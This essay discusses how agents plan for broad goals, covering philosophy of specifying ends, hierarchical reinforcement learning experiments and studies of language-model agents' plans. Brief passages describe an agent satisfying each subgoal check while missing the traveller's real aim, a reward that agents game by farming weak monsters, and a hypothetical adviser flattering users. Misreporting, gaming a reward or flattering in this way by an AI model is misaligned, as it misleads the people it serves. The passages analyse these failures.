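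Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar distinction for machines in *What Are Plans For?* (1990). They preferred to think of a plan as a communication, like instructions from another person, rather than as a program that fixes a procedure to carry out. Someone told to "turn left at the church" still has to recognise the church, choose between two left turns, and do something sensible if the road is closed. Their earlier program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin dodges bees and kicks blocks of ice at them. Pengi had no plan. It chose its moves based on its immediate surroundings, which it represented in terms such as "the bee I am chasing". But the game had clear dangers and a clear purpose, so Pengi's success is evidence about acting without a plan, not about handling broad goals.

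Dorst connects this approach to design through the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Much of a designer's work is routine and involves no real choice, and a problem arises only when the routine breaks down. Research should then focus on the particular difficulty the designer faces at that moment, because the designer may never have a complete picture of the problem.

If plans are aids to action, a plan for a broad goal can leave gaps. "Spend the afternoon somewhere pleasant" is a useful line in a holiday plan if the person following it can recognise a pleasant place. A program without that ability couldn't carry out the step. On this view, broad goals are less of an obstacle to planning, but only because the plan relies on the judgement of whoever follows it. The view doesn't explain what makes one judgement better than another.

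### Causes and constituents

Philosophers study this question as part of practical reason, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes as the capacity to settle what to do by reflection. A central dispute is whether reason can assess our ends (the things we aim at) or only find means to them. Aristotle seems to favour the second view, because he says we deliberate about what is "toward" the end.

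Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, replies that Aristotle's phrase covers two different relations. In the first, the means causes an end that is already settled, as when a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. In the second, something counts in itself as achieving some or all of the end, rather than causing it. Wiggins calls such things constituents of the end. For example, a long lunch with old friends is part of what makes a holiday good. One of Wiggins's examples is someone who wants an interesting holiday and has to work out what would qualify as one before looking for ways to bring it about.

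People can carry out some parts of an action without asking what counts as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses a salad recipe to explain the philosopher Candace Vogler's view. Buying watercress is a means to making the salad, and chopping the hazelnuts is part of making it. The cook can do both without wondering what a good salad is, because the recipe already defines it. Vogler treats an end as the point where an action stops, so a cook who keeps chopping nuts after finishing the salad is acting irrationally. "Be helpful" has no such stopping point until somebody decides what the help will consist of. Vogler also says that people can tie their shoes without consulting a large-scale conception of the good, which is a reasonable warning against deriving every action from the broadest goal.

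Kolnai (1962) took a more radical position in *Deliberation is of Ends*. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* summarises it as the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Working out which flight arrives first is discovering a fact, and someone with no wish to travel could do it equally well. If Kolnai is right, what GPS does is closer to theoretical reasoning, even when it results in action. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which booking a flight counts as practical, but it explains why better search doesn't help someone who hasn't decided what to aim for.

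Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system in which French government bodies and their contractors invested about half a billion francs during the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would sit down, enter a destination and ride straight there, with no stops or changes. That description was too vague for the engineers even to ask suppliers to bid for a part. They first had to decide what they wanted built, and Millgram calls this kind of thinking specification.

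Henry Richardson argued in his doctoral dissertation that people can rationally specify their ends, and he defined specification more exactly in a 1990 article about moral norms. If someone's end is to exercise more, "Swim twice a week at the pool near work" specifies it, because anyone who did this would be exercising more and because it adds relevant detail about what to do, when and where. "Swim twice a week in green trunks" doesn't meet the definition, because it adds a detail irrelevant to exercise.

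*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) distinguishes specification from deducing what to do from a rule and from reasoning about means. Specification is possible because our initial ends and norms need not be strictly universal. If "keep your promises" covered every possible promise, an exception would contradict it. Most people take it to apply generally, so they can make it more precise without giving it up.

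### What stops a specification from being arbitrary?

The obvious objection is that a broad end can be specified in many ways, and nothing in the definition favours one over another. Someone who wants more exercise could decide to walk to the bakery every morning. More worryingly, an adviser who thinks people are always better off hearing good news could specify "be helpful" as "tell people what they want to hear". If we may choose any specification, we can use deliberation about ends to justify whatever we already wanted to do.

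Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), draws on Aristotle to reply that we should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all our ends, and that a trained perception of the situation helps us see which ends are relevant. Someone who also wants a bad knee to heal has a reason to swim rather than walk, and they didn't invent that reason to justify swimming. Similarly, an adviser who wants clients to make sound decisions has a reason not to flatter them.

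This works in ordinary cases, because most people have many ends and can't easily give them up. But coherence isn't enough by itself. We can see this using the exact definition that Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998). Their method divides a set of items into those a person accepts and those the person rejects. If two items fit together, the person should accept both or reject both. If they clash, the person should accept one and reject the other. Each of these constraints has a weight, and the most coherent division satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

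Suppose someone is deciding whether to visit a sick parent, keep to a budget, and buy an expensive ticket. The ticket fits with the visit and conflicts with the budget. Accepting the visit and the ticket while rejecting the budget satisfies both constraints. Keeping the budget and rejecting the other two also satisfies them, so two opposite answers are equally coherent.

The same thing happens with any number of items. If we swap the accepted and rejected items, pairs that were together stay together and pairs that were apart stay apart, so the total weight doesn't change. To break the tie, Thagard and Verbeurgt let some items have priority from the start. That priority can't come from the constraints, since they produced the tie.

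The best division is also hard to compute. Twenty items can be divided in more than a million ways, and each additional item doubles the number. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

Richardson might well reject this picture of deliberation. Garver, in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes him as saying that practical reasoning can't usefully be formalised as having a "logic" of its own. Richardson's account also includes trained perception, and a perceptive person would see that the visit matters more than the budget. But then perception settles part of what coherence was supposed to settle, and people with different training may see different things. His reply is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't give us a procedure that leads everyone to the same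 specification.

Experience can provide another check. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says that adults learn what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised, and that someone with a large ambition can try out parts of it first. A person who dreams of a year at sea could start with a week on a boat. If they hate it, they have learned something they couldn't have learned by comparing their existing goals. But some decisions can't be tried out on a small scale first, as Rittel and Webber saw in public works.

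It may also be impossible to do all the specifying in advance. Specification became popular in bioethics as a way to get from abstract principles to decisions about particular cases. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the opposing thesis that nobody can fully state how moral properties relate to non-moral ones. If that is right, no list of specified principles will cover every case, so people would have to keep specifying as new cases came up, much as Simon's architect keeps adding requirements.

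The need for specification arises well below the level of ultimate ends, including in travel arrangements. This addresses a more practical doubt that Richardson also considers, which is that people rarely deliberate as far as an ultimate end and that only philosophers worry about such things.

### Helping one traveller

Suppose the traveller in Chicago who wanted a refundable flight to Tokyo for under $900 had instead written, "My father is having an operation in Tokyo on Wednesday morning. I want to be there, and I have about $900. Please help."

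An agent could treat this as a booking task and break it into subgoals: a flight, a hotel near the hospital and a train from the airport. The flexible fare on Tuesday's flight costs $870, so the agent buys it, reserves a room and checks every confirmation. Each subgoal passes its test, but a flight that leaves Chicago around midday on Tuesday lands in Tokyo on Wednesday afternoon, after the operation.

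A better decomposition would have included "arrive before Wednesday morning". That requirement comes from understanding why the traveller wants to go, not from splitting the trip into a flight, a hotel and a train. In Wiggins's terms, being there before the operation is a constituent of the help, and the ticket is only a means to it.

Now suppose the agent starts by specifying what would help. Monday's flight costs $1,150 with a refundable fare and $890 without one. The traveller wants to arrive in time and spend no more than about $900, and would probably also like the option to change the return date if the father recovers slowly. Neither fare provides all three, so the agent has to judge which one the traveller could give up. "About $900" might be all the money the traveller has, or just a guess at what flights cost.

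Richardson's test of fit would help here if the agent knew the traveller's other ends. But Richardson describes someone reasoning about their own ends, and the agent has only a short message from someone else. The agent could ask the traveller for more information. One question about the budget would take a moment to answer, but a questionnaire would be a poor way to treat someone who is worried about their father. So the agent also has to judge which uncertainties are worth asking about, and when its help is finished.

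If the traveller says they can stretch to $1,200, the agent can adopt the goal "reach Tokyo by Tuesday night, on a refundable fare, for under $1,200", and means-ends analysis works as well as it did for the original booking. The decomposition couldn't supply the judgements that led to this goal. Developers of language models try to teach models to make such judgements, partly by training them on people's judgements of helpfulness. The agent may also have to make these judgements again. If the hospital postpones the operation until Friday, the $870 ticket for Tuesday becomes the better choice, even though the flights haven't changed.

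## Does hierarchy help agents that learn by reinforcement, and why?

An agent may not know what its actions do, even when everyone agrees what counts as success. A planner starts with a description of each action, but an agent that learns by reinforcement has to try actions and see what reward follows. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a second level at which the agent makes broader choices. This has helped on some difficult tasks with simulated robots and games. In experiments that separate the possible causes, most of the gain appears to come from better exploration (trying things that may reveal new ways to earn reward), and agents can often explore well without a hierarchy.

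### Actions that last several steps

A program that controls a robot has to act many times a second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds, or 2,000 times a minute. If the program chose among skills that each lasted three seconds, it would make only 20 higher-level choices a minute.

Such a skill is usually called an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, defines an option by where it may start, how it acts, and how likely it is to stop in each situation. For example, the option "leave the room" could start anywhere in the room, move the agent towards the door, and stop in the corridor. By this definition, an ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

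To choose among options, the agent estimates what each is worth. Suppose option o starts in situation s, runs for τ steps and ends in situation s′. If the agent always chooses well afterwards, the option's value is

Q(s, o) = the average of [R + γ^τ × max Q(s′, o′)]

Here R is the reward the agent collects while the option runs, and the maximum covers every option o′ that could start in s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Rewards within R are discounted in the same way.)

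Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is choosing between two options that earn nothing along the way. The first lasts three steps and ends where the best next option is worth 10, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The second lasts one step and ends where the best next option is worth 8, so its value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent should choose the first, but if that option took four steps, its value would fall to 6.56 and the second would be better. The agent can compare the two options without considering their individual steps.

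### Managers and workers

The higher level can set goals instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in the early 1990s, a higher-level policy called the manager sets goals for a lower-level policy called the worker. The worker earns reward for reaching those goals by whatever method it learns, while the manager learns from the reward for the whole task.

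In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nachum, Lee and colleagues built a system of this kind, called HIRO, and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Every few steps, the manager sets a target change in the position of the robot's body and limbs. If the target is four metres east and three metres north, and the robot's first step takes it one metre east, it has three metres to go in each direction. The worker's reward is minus the remaining straight-line distance, or about −4.2. The worker can therefore start learning to move before the robot has ever completed the task.

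The manager is harder to train because the worker keeps changing. Early in training, the manager may have set a goal of five metres north, and the worker may have moved two metres east instead. That record is misleading once the worker has learned to go north. HIRO corrects old records by testing ten possible goals and replacing the original goal with the one most likely to make the current worker repeat the old movements. In this case that might be "two metres east". With this correction, HIRO learned to push blocks out of the way and reach its targets from a few million steps of experience, or a few days of real time.

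### The best policy a hierarchy allows

A hierarchy can also prevent an agent from finding the best policy. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes the best policy overall from a hierarchically optimal policy, which earns the most reward among the policies that the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy meets a weaker standard, in which the policy for each subtask only has to be the best one given the policies for the subtasks below it, regardless of what happens after the subtask ends.

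A robot that learns each subtask separately can miss a better route that its hierarchy allows. In Dietterich's example, a robot in a room with two doors must reach a goal in the next room, and it loses one point per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot can leave by the lower door in two moves or by the upper door in four. If the first subtask is just to leave the room, the robot takes the lower door and needs eight moves in total, when the upper door would have taken six.

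If the designer had instead defined the first subtask as leaving by the lower door, eight moves would be the best result possible within the hierarchy, and further training would not improve it.

With both doors allowed, the designer could fix the problem by adding a penalty of two points for ending at the upper door and six for ending at the lower one. But the designer would need to know how good each door is before the robot has solved the task. A program can guess these values, solve the task, correct the guesses and repeat, though that may take as long as solving the task without a hierarchy.

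Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because it lets an agent reuse subtasks. In another of his examples, a taxi loses two points fetching a passenger and eight delivering them, then earns 20, for a total of 10. His method stores this total as −2 for the fetching and +12 for everything after it. The −2 is the same wherever the passenger wants to go, so the taxi only has to learn it once.

Dietterich also found that subtasks are easy to define badly. If the robot can also move west, a designer might naturally end the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room, since the first subtask also ends when the robot leaves a room. But from most places in the second room a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever.

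### Why longer actions help exploration

An agent that doesn't yet know where the reward is may begin by acting at random. After n random steps back and forth along a line, it is typically about √n steps from where it started, so it needs about 100² = 10,000 steps to get 100 steps away.

Suppose instead that each random choice lasts ten steps. The agent now has to get ten choices away from its starting point, which takes about 10² = 100 choices, or 1,000 steps. In general, making each choice last k times as long divides the time needed to cover a long distance by about k. But an agent that can turn only every ten steps may keep walking past a doorway. Klissarov and colleagues cite experiments from 2008 in which badly matched options made exploration much worse.

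In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) studied this trade-off in problems where actions have fixed effects and the only reward is for reaching the goal. They measured the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. Their measure of exploration difficulty depends on how likely an agent is to solve the problem by acting at random.

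A problem with four actions and a single solution 12 steps long has a learning measure of 4 × 12 = 48, and random choices solve it about once in 4^12, or 16.8 million, attempts. Adding four skills that shorten the solution to seven choices raises the learning measure to 8 × 7 = 56, because the agent has more actions to learn about. But random choices then succeed about once in 8^7, or 2.1 million, attempts, which is eight times as often. Li and colleagues proved that skills can help exploration and harm learning in this way. They also proved that in some environments, skills that are fixed sequences of actions always make exploration harder.

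Skills help most when the solutions to different problems have parts in common. Li and colleagues used an existing method to discover skills, called options, in four environments. With the options, an agent needed less than a thousandth as much experience in two simple grid worlds, 64% as much in a sliding-tile puzzle, and 73% as much with a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube.

### Separating the possible benefits

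By 2019, hierarchical agents had learned robot tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separately tested four explanations that researchers had offered. Two were about learning. A manager that chooses every ten steps has fewer decisions to evaluate, and the value of "go two metres east" may be easier to learn than the value of a force applied to a knee joint. The other two were about exploration. Longer actions take an agent further, and trying random destinations is more useful than trying random joint movements.

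The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot on four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target with and without a maze.

Nachum and colleagues separated hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration by training an ordinary agent on a mix of data, about 30% from a hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own attempts. If managers and workers made learning easier, the ordinary agent should have fallen behind even with good data. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. To do this well, it had to learn from the total reward over several steps at a time. An ordinary agent with the same change but without the hierarchical agent's experience still made almost no progress.

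Nachum and colleagues then tested two other ways to gather good experience. In the first, an agent trained to earn reward took turns with another trained to reach random goals. In the second, five agents were all trained to earn reward, and the program picked one at random to act for several steps at a time. On each task, at least one method matched the hierarchical agents. The first fell short only on the block maze, and the second only on pushing the block aside.

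This is strong evidence that these agents didn't need a manager to choose their goals. It is weaker evidence against hierarchy in general, because the first method still used a policy trained to reach goals, and both methods did better when each policy had its own neural network. Nachum and colleagues also studied just one kind of robot and didn't test whether skills learned on one task helped with another.

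Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, reached a similar conclusion with much longer training on a different kind of problem. They used NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human player takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. Their manager sets the weights on five rewards: exploring the map, returning to earlier levels, finding better armour, eating, and gaining experience. When the character is hungry, for example, the manager can give more weight to eating. It also decides how long to keep the weights, from 1 to 128 steps.

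Over 40 billion steps, this agent learned more slowly than the others at first but overtook them after about 5 billion. It found one branch of the dungeon, which players enter by going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent.

Matthews and colleagues then tested whether the manager helped because it could plan further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With 0.9995, the same is true of a reward 2,000 steps away. A hierarchical agent whose manager used a factor close to 0.99 still beat an ordinary agent that used 0.9995. Adding more kinds of reward also improved the hierarchical agent. Matthews and colleagues attribute the hierarchical agent's advantage to exploration.

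They reached this conclusion partly by elimination. The experiment tested only the manager's foresight, because the worker's discount factor stayed at 0.999. They also didn't train an ordinary agent on the hierarchical agent's experience, as Nachum and colleagues had. Still, the result casts doubt on the common view that hierarchy helps mainly with long-term reasoning.

Other researchers credit hierarchy with different benefits. Klissarov and colleagues describe a manager-and-worker system that did much better than an ordinary agent on video games where rewards came long after the decisions that earned them. They also describe options that helped an agent adapt when its goal moved to a different room. *HiPER* (2026) uses subgoals to work out which of a language-model agent's decisions led to success, and reports that this improves the learning signal on long tasks. These findings don't conflict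 with the robot experiments, which didn't test transfer between tasks or use language models.

### The cost of finishing what you started

Longer actions help exploration because the agent commits to them, but commitment hurts when circumstances change. Suppose a robot is heading for the west door when it slips and ends up beside the east door. If it has to finish "go to the west door" before choosing again, it walks all the way back to the west door.

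Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss in a small grid world. They compared agents that had to finish each subtask with agents that could choose again at every step. They varied this rule separately for training and for use, and measured the average number of steps to the goal.

| What the training prepared the agent for | How the agent acted in use | Average steps |
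|---|---|---:|
| Choosing again at every step | Chose again at every step | 8 |
| Finishing each subtask | Chose again at every step | 11 |
| Finishing each subtask | Finished each subtask | 12 |
| Choosing again at every step | Finished each subtask | 14 |

Letting the conventionally trained agent switch subtasks before finishing them, but only after training, saved one step. Training it to switch this way saved three more. But agents that chose a subtask again at every step from the start of training learned badly, because they lost the exploration advantage of finishing each subtask. Liu and Jing therefore had agents finish their subtasks while gathering experience, then used that experience to learn a policy that could switch at any time.

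In a larger grid with four rooms and random slips, agents with eight options took an average of 28.9 steps when they had to finish each option and 23.4 when they could switch partway through. Agents trained with the new method took 16.8. For simulated robots, being able to switch raised the success rate from 49% to 72% on one task, but by only two or three percentage points on three others. Liu and Jing's guarantee that switching doesn't hurt covers hierarchies with two levels. In deeper hierarchies, switching can hurt because a lower-level subtask may have different rewards from the task above it.

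### Where subgoals come from

In many of these experiments, people supplied part of the hierarchy. Matthews and colleagues wrote the five rewards for NetHack, and in their 2019 experiments, Nachum and colleagues had the managers set goals as positions on a map. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to find useful subgoals for itself.

One approach is to look for bottlenecks, which are places or steps an agent has to go through to reach the rest of the environment. A doorway is a bottleneck, and so is picking up the key to a locked door. A program can find them by comparing successful and failed attempts. The starting square appears in both, while the doorway appears mainly in the successful ones, so the doorway scores higher. This works only after the agent has succeeded a few times and can tell success from failure.

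Other methods encourage options to behave differently from one another. The agent learns a set of options while a second program guesses from the agent's movements which one is running, and the options earn reward when the guess is right. But a robot can earn this reward by twitching each leg in a recognisable way, and Klissarov and colleagues report that such options often cover only a small area.

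An agent can also learn its options directly from the reward for the whole task. This requires the least human design, but the agent tends to end up with options that each stop after one step, or with a single option that runs from start to finish. Either way, it behaves like an agent without a hierarchy.

Option-critic, a well-known method, illustrates why options get shorter. At each step, its rule for learning when to stop compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. If the agent chooses well, choosing again is never worse, because it could choose the same option. If continuing is worth 7.0 and the best alternative is worth 7.1, the rule makes stopping more likely. Small differences like this arise constantly, so the options keep getting shorter.

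The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for switching options. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent in this example would continue. But a person then has to choose the penalty for each environment, and if it is too high, the agent persists with bad options.

An agent can end up relying on a single option for a related reason. Any task of this kind has a best policy that chooses one action at a time, so the agent can earn the most reward without using several options. If one option improves slightly earlier than the others, the agent may use it more often, which gives it more practice, until the others are useless.

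Klissarov and colleagues doubt that a good subgoal has one definition, because researchers want subgoals for different purposes. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one possible standard, which treats two behaviours as different options when they differ in expected reward and ignores distinctions that don't matter for control.

Finding subgoals also takes time, sometimes more than solving the original problem directly. If an agent spends 5 million steps discovering options that save 200,000 steps on each later task, it breaks even after 25 tasks. Klissarov and colleagues therefore expect hierarchy to be most useful when an agent has many long tasks with a similar structure, such as using websites or controlling a household robot. On a single narrow task, the agent may never save as many steps as it spent discovering the options.

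### Sutton's and LeCun's proposals

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers who introduced options, wants agents to set their own subproblems for as long as they run. In his OaK design, short for "options and knowledge", an agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as being near a door, and learns an option that brings it about. It then learns to predict where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect along the way. The agent plans with these predictions and uses what it learns to find new features to pursue.

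Options should take account of the main reward. Suppose the shortest route to a door takes four steps but crosses a puddle and loses 14 points in total, while a dry route takes eight steps and loses 8. An option trained only to reach the door quickly would cross the puddle, and a planner that used it would lose 14 points. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Sutton and his co-authors found in 2023 that options were much more effective for planning when they took account of the main reward.

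Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued since 2022 that a system should learn a model of how the world changes, largely by observing it, and then search for actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives. The model would have several levels. Higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail, and a plan at one level would set targets for the level below. LeCun wants to use trial-and-error learning as little as possible, because it takes so many trials.

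The best argument for planning at several levels is that errors accumulate. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the plan, a plan that needs 100 predictions works about 37% of the time. A plan that needs only ten coarser predictions, each right 95% of the time, works about 60% of the time. But coarse predictions don't specify exactly where the agent will end up, so the lower level may be unable to carry out the plan. Bacchus and Yang found the same problem in planners that work from coarse descriptions.

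Some evidence suggests that the two ideas can work together. Klissarov and colleagues describe Director, a 2022 system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in which a manager and a worker learn inside a model of the world. It performed well in a wide range of environments, and people could inspect its subgoals because the model could turn them into pictures.

The findings about exploration don't settle whether Sutton or LeCun is right. The agents of Nachum and Matthews learned policies directly and never planned with a model, whereas Sutton and LeCun both expect much of the benefit of hierarchy to come from planning. They disagree mostly about where the agent's knowledge and subgoals should come from. Sutton relies on the agent's own actions and the reward they bring, while LeCun relies more on observation. To compare the proposals fairly, researchers would have to give both kinds of agent the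 same tasks and count all the experience and computation each used, including for finding subgoals.

### What a numerical reward leaves out

In all of these experiments, the researchers had already defined the goal as a numerical reward. The robots earned reward for getting closer to a target, and the grid-world agents lost a point for each step. The results therefore show how hierarchy affects the search for a good policy once the agent has a measure of success. They are relevant to the claim that planning for broad goals takes too much computation, but they can't show whether an agent could work out what a broad goal requires.

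Most earlier research on NetHack used the game's score as the reward, but an agent can increase its score without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. Matthews and colleagues instead rewarded their agents for uncovering new parts of the map, because this leads them deeper into the dungeon. A better hierarchy wouldn't have fixed the problem with the original reward, and might only have made the agent kill weak monsters more efficiently.

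Researchers could recognise that mistake because they knew what progress in NetHack looks like. The manager in a hierarchical agent learns which subgoals are useful from the reward they eventually bring. For a goal like "be helpful", somebody first has to decide what the reward should measure. If it measures the wrong thing, the manager will learn to set the wrong subgoals.

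## Do language-model agents do better with an explicit plan?

A language-model agent can write a plan in words before it acts, so it doesn't have to discover its subgoals by trial and error. Many scaffolds prompt it to write one. In controlled comparisons, however, giving an agent its own plan as text barely changed how often it succeeded. Scaffolds that made the agent work through the plan in a particular way, or let it try several plans, sometimes helped a lot, but the benefit varied widely between models and tasks.

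### Ways to organise an agent

In ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), the simplest common design, the model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. An agent booking the Tokyo flight would look up Friday's fares, see that the refundable one costs $1,040, and then try Tuesday. The model may think several steps ahead, but it doesn't have to write down a full plan.

In a plan-then-execute design, the model first writes a list of steps, then carries them out in response to a second prompt. If the list is "choose the cheapest Friday flight, check the refund rules, pay", the agent has no step for when the refundable Friday fare is too expensive. Many versions therefore let the agent revise the remaining steps as it goes.

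Other scaffolds use separate copies of a model to plan and to act. One copy, the orchestrator, splits the trip into a flight and a hotel, assigns each to another copy, called a worker, and combines their results. A worker with a single subgoal has less to process and keep track of, but the hotel worker's input may not show that the flight lands a day later.

### Agents often depart from their own plans

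Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared these approaches using three openly available models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. The tasks were household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it used ReAct with no written plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan, wrote a plan of that type, and received it as part of the prompt for the same ReAct loop. In the third, it chose a type of plan and the scaffold ran the task as that type requires, so the model could not ignore the structure.

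For the second condition, Oota and colleagues measured how often agents kept to their plans. They counted a run if the agent carried out, in the declared order, every step that the checking program could match to an action, even if it took other actions in between. By this standard, agents kept to 22–27% of their plans on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on SWE-bench and 42–68% on WebArena. Gemma had the lowest figure, 12% on SWE-bench.

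The three models kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some of this fall is expected, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would keep to 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans, which is close to DeepSeek's results. Gemma's fall from 50% to 5% is much too steep to explain this way.

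The percentages are rough because even people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Oota and colleagues had two people check 100 of the runs. Their agreement with each other was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34, so it was about as reliable as a person.

Departing from a plan may also be sensible. An agent that sees the mug on the table has no reason to follow the step "open the cupboard and look for the mug". Agre and Chapman, who thought of plans as instructions to interpret, would have expected this. We have to judge whether plans help by how often the agents succeeded.

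### Written plans and enforced plans

Adding a written plan to the ReAct prompt raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six. The change was never more than five percentage points. Enforcing a plan's structure had larger effects, which depended on the type of plan.

Oota and colleagues tested four types. With a predefined plan, the agent follows a fixed list of steps. With a sequential plan, it can revise the rest of the list after each step. With a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator hands subgoals to workers. With search, the agent writes up to four competing plans and tries each one separately, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt. These are DeepSeek's success rates:

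| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct without a written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| ReAct with its own plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search among several plans | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Type of plan chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1% | 41.5% |

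The best type of enforced plan raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, compared with a plan the agent could ignore. But the 92% comes from search, which tried more than three plans per task on average. To check whether extra attempts explained the gain, Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct three times on each task and let the same judge choose among the attempts, which solved only 53% of ALFWorld tasks. The rate was still only 60% when they counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain.

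On SWE-bench, three ReAct attempts and a judge reached 41%, only three points below the best enforced plan. The fixed list of steps did slightly worse there than no plan. Enforcing a plan is therefore not enough by itself. An agent fixing a bug may know too little about the code when it writes its plan for a rigid list to be useful.

Search also needs a task that the agent can restart. The simulated home in ALFWorld resets between attempts, but an agent that has bought the wrong ticket can't go back to before the purchase. The 84% for hierarchical plans is more relevant to tasks that can't be restarted because it came from single attempts, though the orchestrator and workers used more computation than ReAct did.

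Plans rated more highly weren't much more likely to work. A model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. DeepSeek's unenforced plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.18.

The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan. In eleven of the twelve combinations, using the single best type for every task would have beaten the model's own choices. Oota and colleagues then shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, keeping how often it used each type the same, and success rates barely changed. DeepSeek's expected success rate on ALFWorld was 74.5% with shuffled choices and 72.1% with its own. Letting the models think for longer before choosing didn't reliably help,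 but showing them examples of tasks with suitable types of plan often did.

Choosing well might not have helped much anyway. If DeepSeek had always picked a type that worked when there was one, it would have solved 95% of the ALFWorld tasks. Using search every time, with three tries, solved 98%.

### Good plans that agents can't carry out

A sound plan helps little if the agent clicks the wrong button. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tests planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. It uses three small, cheap models and treats expert-written subgoals as the standard for a good plan.

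The main model, GPT-5 nano, missed only 4% of the experts' steps in its plans. Its most common fault was too much detail. Its plans averaged five or six subgoals, compared with three in the experts' plans, and 29% of its steps matched nothing in the experts' plans. Its plans were shorter and closer to the experts' when it had to write them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for specifying what each action requires and changes.

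To test execution alone, Aghzal and colleagues gave the agents the experts' subgoals and checked whether they could achieve them. They concluded that difficulty turning subgoals into the right clicks and typing limited the agents more than poor planning did. These were weak models, and planning may limit a stronger model more than execution does. GPT-5 nano judged most of the results, including its own, and only some were checked by hand.

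The agent succeeded substantially more often when it replanned once after seeing how the site behaved. The revised plans resembled the experts' plans less than the original ones did. For example, the PDDL plans exactly matched 68% of expert steps before the revision and 59% after it. This suggests that the agent benefited from what it had learned about the site, not from planning more like an expert.

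### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five stronger models on 139 questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each. GAIA questions have definite answers and require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. The study compared three scaffolds, the first of which was ReAct. The second had a planner divide the task, an actor carry out the parts and a rater review progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without using any tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

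On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-percentage-point gap was the largest in the experiment, but it excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in fetching web pages. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners, so 14 points is probably too low. The 28-point estimate may be too high, because excluding the failed runs may have removed some of the harder questions.

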